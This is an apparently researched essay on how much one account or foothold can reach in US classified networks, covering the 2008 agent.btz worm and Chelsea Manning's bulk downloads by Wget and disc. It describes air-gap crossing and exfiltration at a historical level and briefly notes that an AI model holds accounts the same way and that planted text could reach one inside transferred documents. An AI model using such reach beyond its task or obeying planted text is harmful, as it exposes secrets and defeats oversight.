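# How Far One Position Reaches in Military Networks: Evidence from Three Insider Leaks and the 2008 Compromise

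## Classified networks, accounts and the meaning of reach

The United States government keeps military and intelligence secrets on computer networks that have no direct connection to the public internet. Hundreds of thousands of people work on these networks, including soldiers, analysts, diplomats, contractors and repair technicians. Each has a position in a network, meaning an account and the machines it works on, that gives access to some of the stored information. Outsiders rarely learn how much information a position gives access to. Most of what the public knows comes from agent.btz, a computer worm that spread through military machines in 2008, and from the leaks by the Army analyst Chelsea Manning, the National Security Agency contractor Edward Snowden and the Air National Guardsman Jack Teixeira.

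### Levels, compartments and networks

US officials classify information at one of three levels, according to the harm they expect its disclosure would cause. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the threshold at damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. An official in real doubt between two levels must choose the lower one.

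Three levels sort information only coarsely, so agencies also use compartments. A compartment is a set of classified information open only to people an agency has specifically admitted, and a Top Secret clearance alone is not enough. Intelligence agencies protect their sources and methods this way and call the information "sensitive compartmented information". The order also provides for special access programs, which put further restrictions on a specific class of information. Only a few senior officials may create one, and unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its level would not protect it.

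Three networks recur in the cases. The Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, or SIPRNet, carries information up to Secret. Takai and Ferguson (2011), in *Joint Statement for the Record*, described it to the Senate as a classified internet that the Defense Department created in the mid-1990s. It works much like the public internet. Each organization runs its own local network and chooses what to show everyone else, mostly on web pages. A search returns links from any connected department or agency that grants the searcher access. SIPRNet holds much more than intelligence. Thomas Ferguson, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, listed operations data, budgets and personnel data at a hearing recorded in *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2012).

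The Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS) carries Top Secret and compartmented intelligence. Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said it dates from the Gulf War, when the agency needed a way to send secure voice and video to the Pentagon (Breaking Defense, 2023). It has long outgrown that purpose, and an official said in a 2019 Department of Defense article that people now used it as "the daily system". NSANet is the internal classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

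An air gap is the absence of a direct connection between such a network and the public internet. Takai and Ferguson described every SIPRNet connection as physically protected and "cryptographically isolated", meaning that encryption keeps its traffic separate from all other traffic. An air gap prevents a stranger on the internet from connecting to a classified machine and a user from emailing a secret file to a newspaper. It does not prevent people from bringing in malicious software on a disc or thumb drive, or from taking documents out on those devices or on paper.

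Forces in the war zones routinely carried data by hand. Ferguson told the senators that they used removable media to move information between networks of different classification, and from American systems to allied ones. An air gap also does not limit how far someone can go once inside. A person or program with a position on SIPRNet shares a network with about two thousand other locations.

### Clearance, account and need to know

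Under Obama's order, a person may have access to classified information on three conditions. An agency must have found the person eligible, which is what people usually mean by a clearance. The person must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, which the order defines as a determination that the recipient requires specific information to carry out or assist an authorized government function.

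An account lets a computer identify a user and apply a list of permissions. Nothing guarantees that the list matches the third condition.

Software can easily enforce clearances and accounts. A person's clearance seldom changes, so an administrator can check it once, before creating the account. After that, the software only has to check that the user has logged in correctly. Need to know is harder to enforce because the documents a person needs depend on their tasks, which change from week to week. Somebody first has to write down which duties require which files, in a form the software can test.

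The need-to-know rule developed around paper and let whoever held a document decide who else could see it. *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (Air Force Inspector General, 2023) quotes a 1995 presidential order that still left it to an "authorized holder" to determine whether a prospective recipient requires the information. This works tolerably well when a colleague comes to the desk and asks for a folder. On a searchable network, people can open a page without asking, so the holder who posts it in effect decides once for several hundred thousand strangers.

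Ferguson told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that site owners chose who could enter their sites, and that anyone on SIPRNet could open anything without a password. Many owners left their pages open. Those who restricted access mostly relied on passwords, which Takai and Ferguson thought unworkable at that scale because someone had to administer thousands of them and decide who should have one.

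The State Department sent its diplomatic reports to 65 agencies and left each agency to control who could read them. Its under secretary for management, Patrick Kennedy, said at the same hearing that it would be a "grave mistake" for his department to specify which private or lieutenant should see which cable. His objection was reasonable, since a diplomat in Washington is badly placed to know what a given lieutenant is working on. But it meant that the State Department relied on the Defense Department for a judgment that the Defense Department had left to the owners of individual sites.

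Role-based access software narrows this gap by granting files according to the user's job. Takai and Ferguson expected such controls to keep a financial analyst out of bulk intelligence data. But they acknowledged that someone would still have to sort out the many roles and decide what each should see, and that a general intelligence analyst or an operational planner would still need "enormous amounts of data" whatever the technology. Even software that enforced need to know perfectly would therefore give people in these jobs wide access.

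The confusion persisted in 2023, more than a decade after that testimony, when the Air Force Inspector General found that some personnel took a clearance and a working JWICS account as approval to examine anything they could find there. The Inspector General judged the old approach, which made need to know the responsibility of the person granting access, insufficient for the volume of digital information now within reach. The Inspector General also pointed to computer specialists, for whom the gap between access and need to know is especially wide. They must get into a system to maintain it, but they have no need to read the intelligence stored on it. Checking only whether they have an account cannot show which of the two they are doing.

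### Why access widened after 2001

Pages on SIPRNet were open partly through neglect, but policy had also favored wider access for years. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the 9/11 Commission concluded that agencies had held on to information that others could have used. It blamed incentives, because nobody was penalized for classifying too much or failing to share. Agencies therefore kept a "need-to-know" culture, which the commissioners wanted to replace with a "need-to-share" one. They recommended rewards for sharing, and one of their proposals for reorganizing the government called for a network-based system that would cross the old boundaries between agencies.

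Congress passed several laws to strengthen sharing, including the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, and the intelligence agencies followed with rules of their own. The main one was Intelligence Community Directive 501, which made agencies "stewards" of their information with a duty to provide it to others, according to Nextgov's *DNI releases new information-sharing policy* (2009). A summary of the policy, *Information Sharing and Audit Data*, also lists a "responsibility to discover" information that might help with an assigned mission and a "responsibility to request" it once found. Looking beyond one's own files became part of an analyst's job, which must have made improper searches harder to recognize.

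Ferguson said the Pentagon "took a risk" so that forces in the war zones could search SIPRNet's databases, download what they found and move it quickly. The users had passed background investigations, and security staff worried mainly about outside intruders.

These changes did not repeal the need-to-know requirement. Obama's order told agencies to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible", but only to people who met all three conditions, and the 2004 act had called for role-based access. Sharing was built first. It required only a connection and a search engine, while restricting access meant laboriously sorting roles and files.

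Officials also continued to value broad access after it had harmed them. In March 2011, when American diplomatic cables were already on the WikiLeaks website, Senator Susan Collins told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the need to share "must replace" the need to know. In the same statement, she asked about limiting access by role. She and the committee's chairman, Joseph Lieberman, feared that agencies would go back to hoarding information. They could point to recent failures to share it, including one before the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, when an FBI-led task force did not tell the Army what it knew about the gunman's contacts.

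### How many people, how many machines

The public figures are patchy and often measure different things. *Lynn Lists Aerospace, Cyber-Age Challenges* (Gilmore, 2010) reports that in January 2010 the deputy defense secretary, William Lynn, counted 15,000 computer networks across 4,000 installations in 88 countries. That total includes the department's classified and unclassified networks. For SIPRNet alone, Takai and Ferguson reported about 2,000 locations and between 400,000 and 500,000 Defense Department users in March 2011. The user figure would not include people who connected through other departments' networks.

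Recent user counts for JWICS conflict. Cossa said in December 2023 that it had "over a million users", according to Breaking Defense. MeriTalk, covering another of his talks in October 2024, reported hundreds of thousands. One figure may count accounts and the other active people, but that is a guess. On the Secret side, MeriTalk reported in April 2024 that more than 300,000 Defense Department employees had moved to a classified version of Microsoft's office software. That is a minimum for the number of people working at that level, since it leaves out anyone who had not yet moved. *Defending networks is only part of the job* (2025), from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks, gives a much larger figure of "millions of users", but this covers networks of all kinds.

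DISA is also merging its separate single-purpose networks into "a single, secure SECRET fabric", its director, Stanton (2026), told senators in *Statement for the Record*. Separate networks are a crude but effective limit on what a user can reach, and merging them removes that limit. Stanton described a replacement design that keeps checking every user and device and grants access to data according to the mission. If the checks are good, a position in the merged network could give access to less than it did before. That depends on someone having sorted the roles and files, which Takai and Ferguson found so difficult in 2011.

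### Reach, and what someone takes

Reach here means the data and machines that a person or program can open, copy or change from one position in a network. Permitted reach is the part that the system lets them open from that position without anyone else's credentials, whether or not the job requires it. A user can therefore break the need-to-know rule without going beyond permitted reach. Extended reach is whatever else they gain access to, for instance by using a colleague's password. "Taken" refers to what someone removed from the network, which is usually less than they could open and may be more than anyone later publishes.

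The ability to read information should be considered separately from the ability to change it. Obama's order requires systems to keep unauthorized people out and also to protect the integrity of information, meaning that nobody has altered or destroyed it since it left its source. Computers usually have separate permissions for reading and editing, so thousands of people may be able to read a page that only three can edit. People whose accounts can change the systems themselves or open other users' files, especially system administrators, are called privileged users.

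Altering a document also does a different kind of harm from copying it. Copying leaves the original in place, and the damage depends on who receives the copy, while an altered document can mislead every colleague who relies on it, even if nothing is leaked. When Takai and Ferguson warned of what a single authorized user could do, they listed "manipulate" alongside "copy" and "download". Even a large leak is only evidence of what an account could read, and it reveals little about what the same account could have changed.

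These quantities can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A supply clerk needs 300 files to do her job. Her account opens 60,000, because most offices on the network have left their pages unrestricted, and it lets her edit 900 of them. A colleague has told her his password, which opens another 25,000. She copies 2,000 files to a disc, and a newspaper prints 40 of them. Her permitted reach for reading is 60,000 files, 200 times what her work requires, and with the borrowed password her reach is 85,000. An estimate of that reach based on the 40 printed files would be too low by a factor of more than 2,000, and one based on the disc would be too low by a factor of more than 40.

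A program could do the clerk's job, since software on a network also works through accounts, and the permissions on those accounts do not depend on whether a person or an AI model is using them. The four cases give partial measurements of the reach of a few positions, and each case became public because something went wrong. What can so few cases show about the reach of other positions, including one held by software?

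## 2008: the agent.btz worm and Operation Buckshot Yankee

Agent.btz is a computer worm, a program that spreads between computers by copying itself. In 2008 it spread through US military networks, including SIPRNet and JWICS, and the Pentagon spent more than a year removing it. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all had government-issued accounts, whereas agent.btz spread without an account or clearance of its own. It began with a foothold, a networked machine or account that an intruder or an outsider's software controls, and each foothold could lead to more.

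Deputy Defense Secretary Lynn told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2010 that until the worm appeared, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated", according to the Center for Homeland Defense and Security (CHDS).

### How the worm moved

Agent.btz spread mainly on thumb drives, using autorun, a Windows feature that started a program on a drive as soon as someone plugged the drive in. MITRE's *Agent.btz* (2017), an entry in the research organization's public catalogue of hacking techniques and tools, describes the cycle. On an infected computer, the worm copied itself to removable drives along with a small file of instructions. When someone plugged one of those drives into another computer, Windows followed the instructions and started the worm. That computer then infected other drives.

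GAO's *Defense Department Cyber Efforts* (2011), a review by Congress's audit office, defines a worm as a program that spreads without human involvement. But agent.btz relied heavily on people moving thumb drives between computers, which troops in Iraq and Afghanistan did constantly. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked* (November 2008) reports that many officers there wore thumb drives loaded with crucial information on lanyards around their necks. In his 2010 talk, Lynn described how someone in the Middle East used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Nothing in his account suggests bad intent. Text planted to misdirect an AI model could cross in the same way, inside a document that someone had good reason to transfer.

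Once running, the worm collected the user's name, the machine's network addresses and the addresses of the servers the machine relied on, according to MITRE. It also requested a further, encrypted program from a particular internet address. Receiving that program could have made the infection much more dangerous. Computer experts said in 2008 that agent.btz could let an attacker control a machine remotely and take files from it, the Los Angeles Times reported.

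That request had almost no route out of SIPRNet or JWICS. Noah Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, wrote that the two networks had only minimal connections to the public internet. He quoted the blog Threat Level, which had argued that without those connections intruders could not use the backdoor or even know that the worm had reached a military network.

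The first half of that argument is fairly strong, because an outsider cannot exchange messages with a machine that never receives the replies. The second half does not account for what the worm left on the drives. *Agent.btz*, an analysis on Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes a container file that the worm created on every flash drive connected to an infected computer. The file held information about that computer and a log of the worm's activity there. The worm used it to store data that it could not send directly over the internet. When someone later plugged the drive into another infected computer, the worm copied the file onto that computer.

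A thumb drive could therefore carry the worm into a classified network and carry a description of that network out. Suppose an officer plugs an infected drive into a SIPRNet machine. The worm records the user's name and the network addresses and writes them to the drive. A week later the officer uses the same drive on an unclassified laptop that also has the worm and is connected to the internet. The laptop now holds the record, and an outsider who controls the laptop can collect it. This could work without a cable between the two networks, as long as someone used the same drive on both. It would have been slow and would have depended on luck, and no one has shown publicly that it happened.

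The record would have resembled an address book, useful to someone planning a second intrusion, and would have contained no war plans. Other spies evidently wanted such files. Securelist found that Red October, a later and far more sophisticated espionage program, had a component that searched thumb drives for the files agent.btz had left behind. The known versions of that component date from 2010 and 2011. Securelist estimated that tens of thousands of drives worldwide contained the files. Analysts had published the key for decoding the worm's logs in 2008, so anyone who picked up such a drive could read the record, even if they had no connection to the worm.

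### Discovery and spread

Analysts at the National Security Agency discovered the worm in October 2008 when they noticed a program on a classified network trying to send signals to the outside, Ellen Nakashima reported in *The Washington Post* in December 2011. The air gap kept the signals from reaching their destination and presumably made them easier to notice, because the network had no internet connection. It would have helped less against a program that sent no signals and only wrote to drives.

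Agent.btz had been on anti-malware lists since late June, according to an editor's note in a November 2008 newsletter from SANS (2008), a security training institute. The note suggested that the department examine its own protection before banning drives wholesale. This criticism is fair but perhaps incomplete, because a scanner that recognized one variant might have missed another. Securelist counted dozens of variants, and the Los Angeles Times reported that officials did not know whether the version on the classified networks matched the one circulating elsewhere.

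Early reports were vague about where the worm had spread. The Los Angeles Times wrote that it had struck hard within Central Command, the headquarters for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and had penetrated at least one highly protected classified network. An Air Force commentary, USAFE's *Protecting the network*, placed infected computers "all across the DoD network". Nakashima's article was more specific, reporting that the worm was on both SIPRNet and JWICS, according to a summary by the legal scholar Robert Chesney in *Uncertain Rules of Engagement in Cyberspace* (2011). Nakashima also reported that most of the infections were in Afghanistan, and that investigators collected thousands of thumb drives but never identified the one that started the infection.

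Lynn (2010) sounds more certain. He wrote in the *Foreign Affairs* article *Defending a New Domain* that the compromise began when an infected flash drive was inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and that the code then uploaded itself to a network run by Central Command. The public evidence cannot support so exact an account, though investigators may have traced the infection to a region, or even a base, without finding the drive. In a popular version, a foreign agent left the drive in a parking lot for someone to find, but Securelist could not vouch for that story and had heard several others.

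No one has published a count of infected machines, and for some time the Pentagon could not have produced one. General Kevin Chilton, who headed Strategic Command, then responsible for defending military networks, asked how many computers the department had and how they were set up. He told a conference that he "couldn't get an answer in over a month", Shachtman reported. Lynn's article later put the total at seven million computing devices, but the share infected cannot be calculated without a count of infections. Agent.btz reached unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks, and infected machines in active war zones.

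### The cleanup and the ban

The military called its response Operation Buckshot Yankee. According to Shachtman, it took nearly 14 months of stop-and-go work, a long time for a type of worm that the security company Symantec had rated "Very Low" risk in 2007. He pointed out that the basic countermeasures were simple, since administrators could switch off autorun or commanders could forbid the drives.

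Much of the delay had to do with who was in charge. GAO found that the infected network fell under Strategic Command, the regional command where the machines were, and the individual services. The services owned and directed their own networks, so a regional commander could not simply order the Army's or the Navy's administrators to act. Strategic Command and a subordinate task force sent conflicting instructions through several channels, and local administrators had to work out which procedure was right and which was most urgent. GAO concluded that the confusion significantly slowed the response, and noted that the department still had not fully resolved it as of December 2009.

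The way the worm spread must have made this worse. An infected thumb drive could reinfect a machine that an administrator had just cleaned, at least while autorun was still on. Cleaning one network also achieved little if a different command had not cleaned the network next to it. About a week after the episode became public, officials told the Los Angeles Times that they had cleared a number of networks but did not believe they had removed all of the infection.

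Strategic Command banned thumb drives and other flash media in November 2008. The ban was hard on units in Iraq and Afghanistan, which relied on the drives to share information, and defense officials admitted to the Los Angeles Times that it was drastic. It lasted until February 12, 2010, when the command issued an order allowing limited use. According to an official news report, *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans* (Garamone, 2010), only drives that the government had bought and inventoried could go into Defense Department computers, only for essential missions, and only with approval. Small kits of hardware and software would scan and filter the drives' contents, and units in Afghanistan and Iraq would get the kits first. Vice Admiral Carl Mauney, the deputy commander, said some commanders might not bother using the drives again, since their people had learned to manage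 without them.

For many users the ban did not end then, because the order let each service keep its own restrictions. The Army kept its restrictions until its networks met the new conditions, according to Army News Service's *Ban on USB devices in Army remains for now* (2010). Hoggatt's *Thumb drives/flash media still prohibited on Air Force network* (March 2010) reported that the Air Force also kept its ban while it wrote its own procedures.

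Accounts differ on whether the original ban covered discs. *Cyber Attack Spurs Thumb Drive Ban* (2008), written as the ban took effect, lists recordable CDs, DVDs and floppy disks. The Army's 2010 description mentions memory sticks, thumb drives and camera memory cards, and Garamone likewise mentions only thumb drives and flash media. The later descriptions fit better with the fact that Manning copied files to rewritable discs while the thumb-drive ban was in force. Singling out flash drives made sense against the worm, which needed storage that people write to repeatedly and move between machines. But banning one kind of storage does much less to stop a person from carrying documents out.

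The department also sped up the installation of a system that monitors individual computers for threats, and made security training and software updates mandatory. The largest organizational change was the creation of US Cyber Command, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered in June 2009. The command began work in May 2010 with responsibility for defending all the department's networks. Shachtman wrote that officials had been considering the merger that formed the command before the worm, and that Buckshot Yankee made it happen sooner.

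Much of Lynn's article is about another defense, automatic scanning where military networks meet the open internet. Those scanners would not detect a thumb drive being plugged into a laptop on a base. Lynn seems to have recognized this, because he added that defenders must also be able to hunt for intruders inside their own networks. None of these measures, as he and the others described them, reduced what a legitimate account on SIPRNet could open. They dealt with malicious software getting in and moving around, which was the problem the Pentagon had just had.

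### Was it a serious breach, and who was behind it?

Lynn called the episode the most significant breach of US military computers ever. In the same article he wrote that adversaries had acquired thousands of files from the networks of the United States, its allies and its industry partners, including weapons blueprints and operational plans. He listed no such losses from agent.btz, saying only that it established a "digital beachhead" from which data "could be transferred" to servers under foreign control. By his account, other intrusions are known to have taken more, so this one must have stood out because of where it got to.

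Officials were more direct with Nakashima in 2011. They told her that no evidence showed secrets had reached an enemy. The year before, an officer who worked on the cleanup told Shachtman that it was unclear how much information the worm had grabbed, whether any had got out and who had received it. The two statements are compatible. Bulk theft of classified documents looks unlikely. If investigators had found such a theft, some sign of it would probably have emerged within three years, and the missing internet connection gives a good reason why it would have failed. A small leak of technical details remains possible, because thumb drives could have carried out a few records of user names and network addresses, leaving traces only on the drives and the machines they went into next.

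The question of who wrote the worm is less settled. Lynn stated flatly that a foreign intelligence agency had placed the code on the drive. In November 2008, though, officials had told the Los Angeles Times that they could not say whether an individual hacker or the Russian government was responsible, and that they might never know. Several people who had worked on the cleanup still doubted in 2010 that spies were behind it. One officer told Shachtman that Russian hackers had used the code before, but was unsure whether they were responsible this time.

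Their doubts rested partly on the worm's weakness. It was a variant of a three-year-old program, and an intelligence agency could presumably have built something better. When Shachtman raised this with Lynn, Lynn agreed that the worm "isn't the most capable threat" and said the military needed a new strategy precisely because something so modest could compromise it. He also described the worm as "tied to" a foreign intelligence service, a looser claim than the one in his article, and declined to discuss the forensic evidence.

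The worm's spread among civilians also makes a targeted attack harder to establish. Defense officials told the Los Angeles Times that the worm appeared to be designed for military networks, but the newspaper also noted that it had been circulating on nongovernmental computers for months. In 2011, Kaspersky's software was still detecting it on the machines of 63,021 users in 147 countries, with the most in Russia (24,111). Those figures come from three years after the military infection, so they are weak evidence about where the worm started. They do show that it spread widely on thumb drives, which means it could have reached an American base without anyone aiming it there.

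Securelist reported that Russian speakers had very probably written agent.btz, and that the worm shared file names and an encryption key with Turla, an espionage program that some security researchers have linked to the Russian state. Securelist declined to conclude that the two had the same origin, because the key had been public since 2008 and anyone could have copied it.

An intelligence service might well release an ordinary-looking worm and wait to see where it turned up, so the crude code and wide spread don't rule one out. Lynn may also have seen intelligence that the officers doing the cleanup had not. But he was writing to win support for a new strategy and kept his evidence secret, so his attribution, though plausible, is unproven.

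### What the infection measures

The case is evidence of how widely a foothold can multiply. Who wrote the worm matters little to the question of reach, because the drives would have carried it just as far whoever wrote it. Agent.btz spread from unclassified computers to Secret and Top Secret ones without needing anyone's password. Clearances, compartments and restricted web pages control who may open a file, but they did not affect whether a drive would infect the computer it was plugged into. The three networks looked separate on a diagram, but users connected them by habitually carrying drives from one to another.

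The case offers little evidence of how many documents those footholds could have exposed, because no public source identifies whose computers agent.btz infected or what their accounts could open. A program that a user starts generally runs with that user's permissions, so an infected computer at an intelligence analyst's desk would have put far more within reach than one in a supply office. But an outsider who could not send instructions to the worm could not have used most of that access. One person with a broad account and a blank disc could therefore take more from a single machine than the worm's makers might get from thousands.

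## 2009 to 2010: Manning and the databases open to one analyst

Chelsea Manning had a broad account and a supply of blank discs. In late 2009 the Army sent her to Contingency Operating Station Hammer, a base near Baghdad, as a junior intelligence analyst with a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division. She was in her early twenties. Over the next six months she copied more than 700,000 records from SIPRNet and sent them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. (Court papers from before August 2013 use her former name, Bradley.)

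Manning herself gave the fullest account of what her job let her open. *Transcript*, by the journalist Alexa O'Brien (2013), records the statement Manning read to a military court in February 2013, when she pleaded guilty to some of the charges. As a defendant, she had reasons to present her access as ordinary and her superiors as encouraging, but other testimony supports her on most points about access.

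Manning was an all-source analyst, someone who combines informants' reports, intercepted signals and imagery into an assessment for the commander. The job required a Top Secret clearance, but her account gave her access to nothing above Secret. Captain Casey Fulton, an intelligence officer in the same office, testified in December 2011 that none of its analysts could access anything higher, according to a separate *Transcript* that O'Brien edited. The account still let her read material on far more subjects than a brigade near Baghdad had to deal with.

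### What the account opened

The analysts' main tool was the Combined Information Data Network Exchange, or CIDNE, where Central Command collected reports from Iraq in one database and from Afghanistan in another. Each database covered more than a hundred types of report, including those on informants' tips, roadside bombs and targeting. Thousands of soldiers, civilians and contractors used them. According to O'Brien's record, Manning told the court that she had "unlimited access" to both. The Army had originally planned to send the brigade to Afghanistan, which would have given its analysts a reason to read the Afghan reports. It sent the brigade to Iraq instead, but the analysts could still use the Afghan database.

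The same account gave Manning access to Net-Centric Diplomacy, a State Department database of cables, the written reports that embassies exchange with Washington. She could also read files from two distant headquarters. Those from Southern Command, which oversees the prison at Guantanamo Bay, included assessments of individual detainees. Those from Central Command included the investigation of a May 2009 airstrike in Farah province, Afghanistan, that had reportedly killed many civilians. Manning could also use the "T drive", a shared folder on SIPRNet where the analysts kept their work. Fulton testified that there were no restrictions on pulling material from it.

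The U.S. Army's *Charge Sheet* (2011) gives minimum counts for what Manning took from the main collections. The last column draws on her statement.

| Collection | Records | How Manning came to it |
|---|---|---|
| CIDNE, Iraq | more than 380,000 | Everyday work tool |
| CIDNE, Afghanistan | more than 90,000 | Everyday work tool before the change of orders |
| State Department cables | more than 250,000 | A superior emailed the link |
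| Guantanamo detainee assessments | more than 700 | Searching SIPRNet |
| Farah airstrike files | more than 5 | Searching Central Command's files |
| Video of a 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad | 1 | A colleague found it on the T drive |

The charge sheet describes the two CIDNE databases as "containing" these numbers of records, which makes them sound much smaller than they were. The records Manning sent to WikiLeaks were significant activity reports, short logs of events such as bombings and firefights. She also copied many informants' reports and roadside-bomb reports from the Iraq database to a separate disc as a backup. She said the databases held millions of entries. Her lawyer called the logs a small part of the whole, and Fulton would agree only that they were a part. Even on Fulton's view, the two databases probably held several times what Manning took, and they were only two of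 the sources she could reach with her account.

None of the 22 charges against Manning was for altering a record, but she could add files to the T drive, where she stored finished work for other analysts to use.

### What superiors expected

In late December 2009 Captain Steven Lim, of the brigade's intelligence staff, emailed the whole section a link to the cable database. He told the analysts to look at the cables and use them in their work. Manning said she then read nearly every cable about Iraq and went on to others that interested her. She also said she had been trained, and advised by her superiors, to look at as much information as possible to make connections that others might miss.

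A witness at the trial said much the same about analysts in general. Emptywheel's *Bradley Manning Defense Good Data Miners Are Data Hogs* (2013), a post on a national security blog, quotes testimony that analysts practiced "data mining", which the witness defined as "pulling everything you can from every bit of intelligence assets". They drew on SIPRNet, the T drive and open sources because nobody could predict an attack from a single source.

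Fulton's testimony shows the limits of that encouragement. She saw no work-related reason for Manning to research Guantanamo procedures, Iceland or the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, or to pull all the data from CIDNE's Afghan database. She explained that a good query filtered out superfluous material. But she also said that planners needed to know "everything we can know" about the enemy, and that Manning was good at compiling data. Fulton often went to her for that work. A supervisor who saw a large export running on Manning's screen would have seen what looked like the same kind of compiling.

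Sergeant Chad Madaras did the same job as Manning on the same team and used the same workstation on the opposite shift. According to the *Transcript* edited by O'Brien, he testified that he had never used the State Department system and had not searched for Guantanamo, Iceland or WikiLeaks. Anyone on SIPRNet could open the cables, so his account must have been able to open them too. His use of the account would have shown almost nothing about how much it could open.

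### How embassy cables reached a brigade in Iraq

Senator Susan Collins asked at the 2011 hearing how an Army private working on Iraq could read cables about countries unrelated to the job. That access grew out of the drive to share information after September 11. Charlie Wisecarver, a former chief technology officer of the State Department, said at Manning's trial that the Defense Department had led a program to spread State Department reporting more widely, Courthouse News reported. The program was meant to get "information for the war fighter" onto SIPRNet. It started in 2003 as Horizontal Fusion and became Net-Centric Diplomacy three years later.

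Patrick Kennedy of the State Department told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had asked for the cables and paid for the arrangement. His department chose some of its cables and sent them to the military's network.

Diplomats put captions on cables to control who receives them, and the caption SIPDIS, for "SIPRNet distribution", sent a cable to the shared database. An official in Reykjavik, for example, could make a report available to every SIPRNet user by adding that one word, but had no practical way to restrict it to people who worked on Iceland. Manning's lawyers said at least a million people could read the SIPDIS cables. Wisecarver could not confirm that figure, but he said that 20,000 employees at the State Department alone could view them.

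The database had no further check on users coming from SIPRNet. Marguerite Coffey, who led the department's security review after the leak, knew of no password or other requirement for access from that network, according to O'Brien's *Transcript* of a June 2012 hearing. Manning's defense called the lack of a password undisputed in *Defense Reply to Government Response to Renewed Defense Motion to Dismiss* (2012).

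### What stayed closed

The captions also kept cables out of the SIPRNet database. Wisecarver listed several that marked more sensitive messages, including NODIS, for "no distribution", and EXDIS, for "executive distribution". Other captions covered intelligence and terrorism reporting. Manning had read State Department guidance that a SIPDIS cable could not also carry a caption limiting its distribution. If drafters followed that rule, cables with a restrictive caption never entered the database, and Manning could not have found them there. Coffey said she wasn't sure the rule was so strict, but she had not prepared a cable for ten to fifteen years.

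Kennedy's figures give a rough idea of how much this kept back. He told the senators that the department posted about 250,000 cables to the database and sent 2.4 million to other agencies through other systems over the same period. The first figure is about a tenth of the second. Some of the cables that weren't posted may have been routine messages that nobody thought worth sharing, so secrecy may not fully explain the gap.

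Passwords also worked. Thomas Ferguson, the Pentagon intelligence official, told the same hearing that Manning had obtained classified information that was not password protected. None of the leaked material was above Secret. In *Witness*, O'Brien (2011) reviewed each of the charged items and found that several, including the helicopter video, were not classified. WikiLeaks's breakdown of the cables lists 15,652 as Secret, 101,748 as Confidential and 133,887 as unclassified.

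Manning's access was therefore very wide but had firm limits. The public record shows no sign that she obtained documents that someone had decided in advance to keep off SIPRNet, or material on sites protected by a password.

### Thirteen cables a minute

Manning took the war logs first, using a method that differed little from ordinary work. The laptops crashed often and the SIPRNet connection was slow and unreliable, so she kept backups on paper, on her computers, on the T drive and on rewritable discs. In late December 2009 she began exporting the significant activity reports a month at a time while she did other things. Each of the two tables took about a week. Compressed, all the reports fitted on one disc, which she labeled and left in the open in a conference room. Manning said she had been trained to make such backups, but Fulton testified that the only permitted reason for burning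 discs was to share information with the Iraqis.

On January 8, 2010, Manning put the disc in her trouser pocket, took it to her quarters at the end of her shift and copied it to her own laptop. She returned it at the start of her next shift. The 2008 ban on thumb drives did not stop her because she used a disc.

For the Guantanamo files and the cables, Manning used Wget, a free program that fetches and saves each page on a list of web addresses. Snowden later used similar tools at the NSA. Manning downloaded Wget on an unclassified laptop and knowingly carried it to her SIPRNet machine on a disc. Agent.btz had crossed in roughly the same way, but carried by a user who did not know it was there.

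WikiLeaks counted 251,287 cables. O'Brien's transcript dates the main download to March 28 to April 9, 2010, which is 13 days counting both ends. That is about 19,300 cables a day, or 13 a minute around the clock. If Wget ran only during Manning's shifts of about 12 hours, the rate was nearer 27 a minute. She was doing her daily tasks at the same time. Reading the cables at two minutes each would have taken her about 700 shifts.

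The download was probably uneven. David Shaver, a forensic analyst, found more than 149,000 connections to the server in a single day, Courthouse News reported. When the judge asked whether a person could do that without software, Shaver answered, "Maybe if they were really dedicated." The connections averaged more than 100 a minute, although fetching one cable may take more than one connection.

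Wget alone does not explain the size of the leak. Manning used it to copy the cables, but she copied the Iraq reports faster, and by her account she did so with the database's export function. She took 380,000 of those records in about a week, or some 54,000 a day. A ban on unapproved download tools would have slowed the copying of the cables but left the larger collection exposed. The network checked whether an account was allowed to open a record, but apparently nothing checked how many records the account had opened that day.

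### Did Manning go beyond her permitted reach?

Prosecutors charged Manning with "exceeding authorized access" to a SIPRNet computer, a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. They first argued that she had used her access for a forbidden purpose. The judge, Colonel Denise Lind, rejected that reading of the law, and the prosecutors then relied on her use of Wget, a program that was not approved. The defense replied that no court had ever held that using an unapproved program turned permitted access into forbidden access. EFF, the digital rights group, later made a similar argument to the appeals court, saying that Manning's violation of a written software policy was not a computer crime.

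The appeals court rejected Manning's argument, as the Courage Foundation's *Military court rejects Chelsea Manning's appeal* reports. The ruling settles what the statute covers, but it does not show that she opened anything her account did not already have access to. She could also have opened every cable that Wget fetched by clicking on it. Gerald Mundy, who analyzed the State Department's firewall logs, found no evidence that she had used any tool to defeat the firewall.

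There is one sign that she tried to get further. The charge sheet accuses her of attempting to bypass security mechanisms before March 8, 2010, and the Justice Department later alleged in its case against Assange that he had agreed to help her crack a password. Prosecutors said this could have let her log in under a username that was not hers, making her harder to identify, but they did not allege that the cracking succeeded. On the public evidence, Manning took all the main collections within her permitted reach and had little or no extended reach.

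### How it came to light

Manning lost her access to the analysts' office on May 8, 2010, after an altercation with a colleague. She had downloaded the newest cables a few days earlier, but the file was damaged, and she had intended to copy them again. She still had some access after her removal from the office. In its charge sheet, the U.S. Army dated one more item, an unclassified list of 74,000 email addresses for American forces in Iraq, to the period from May 11 to May 27.

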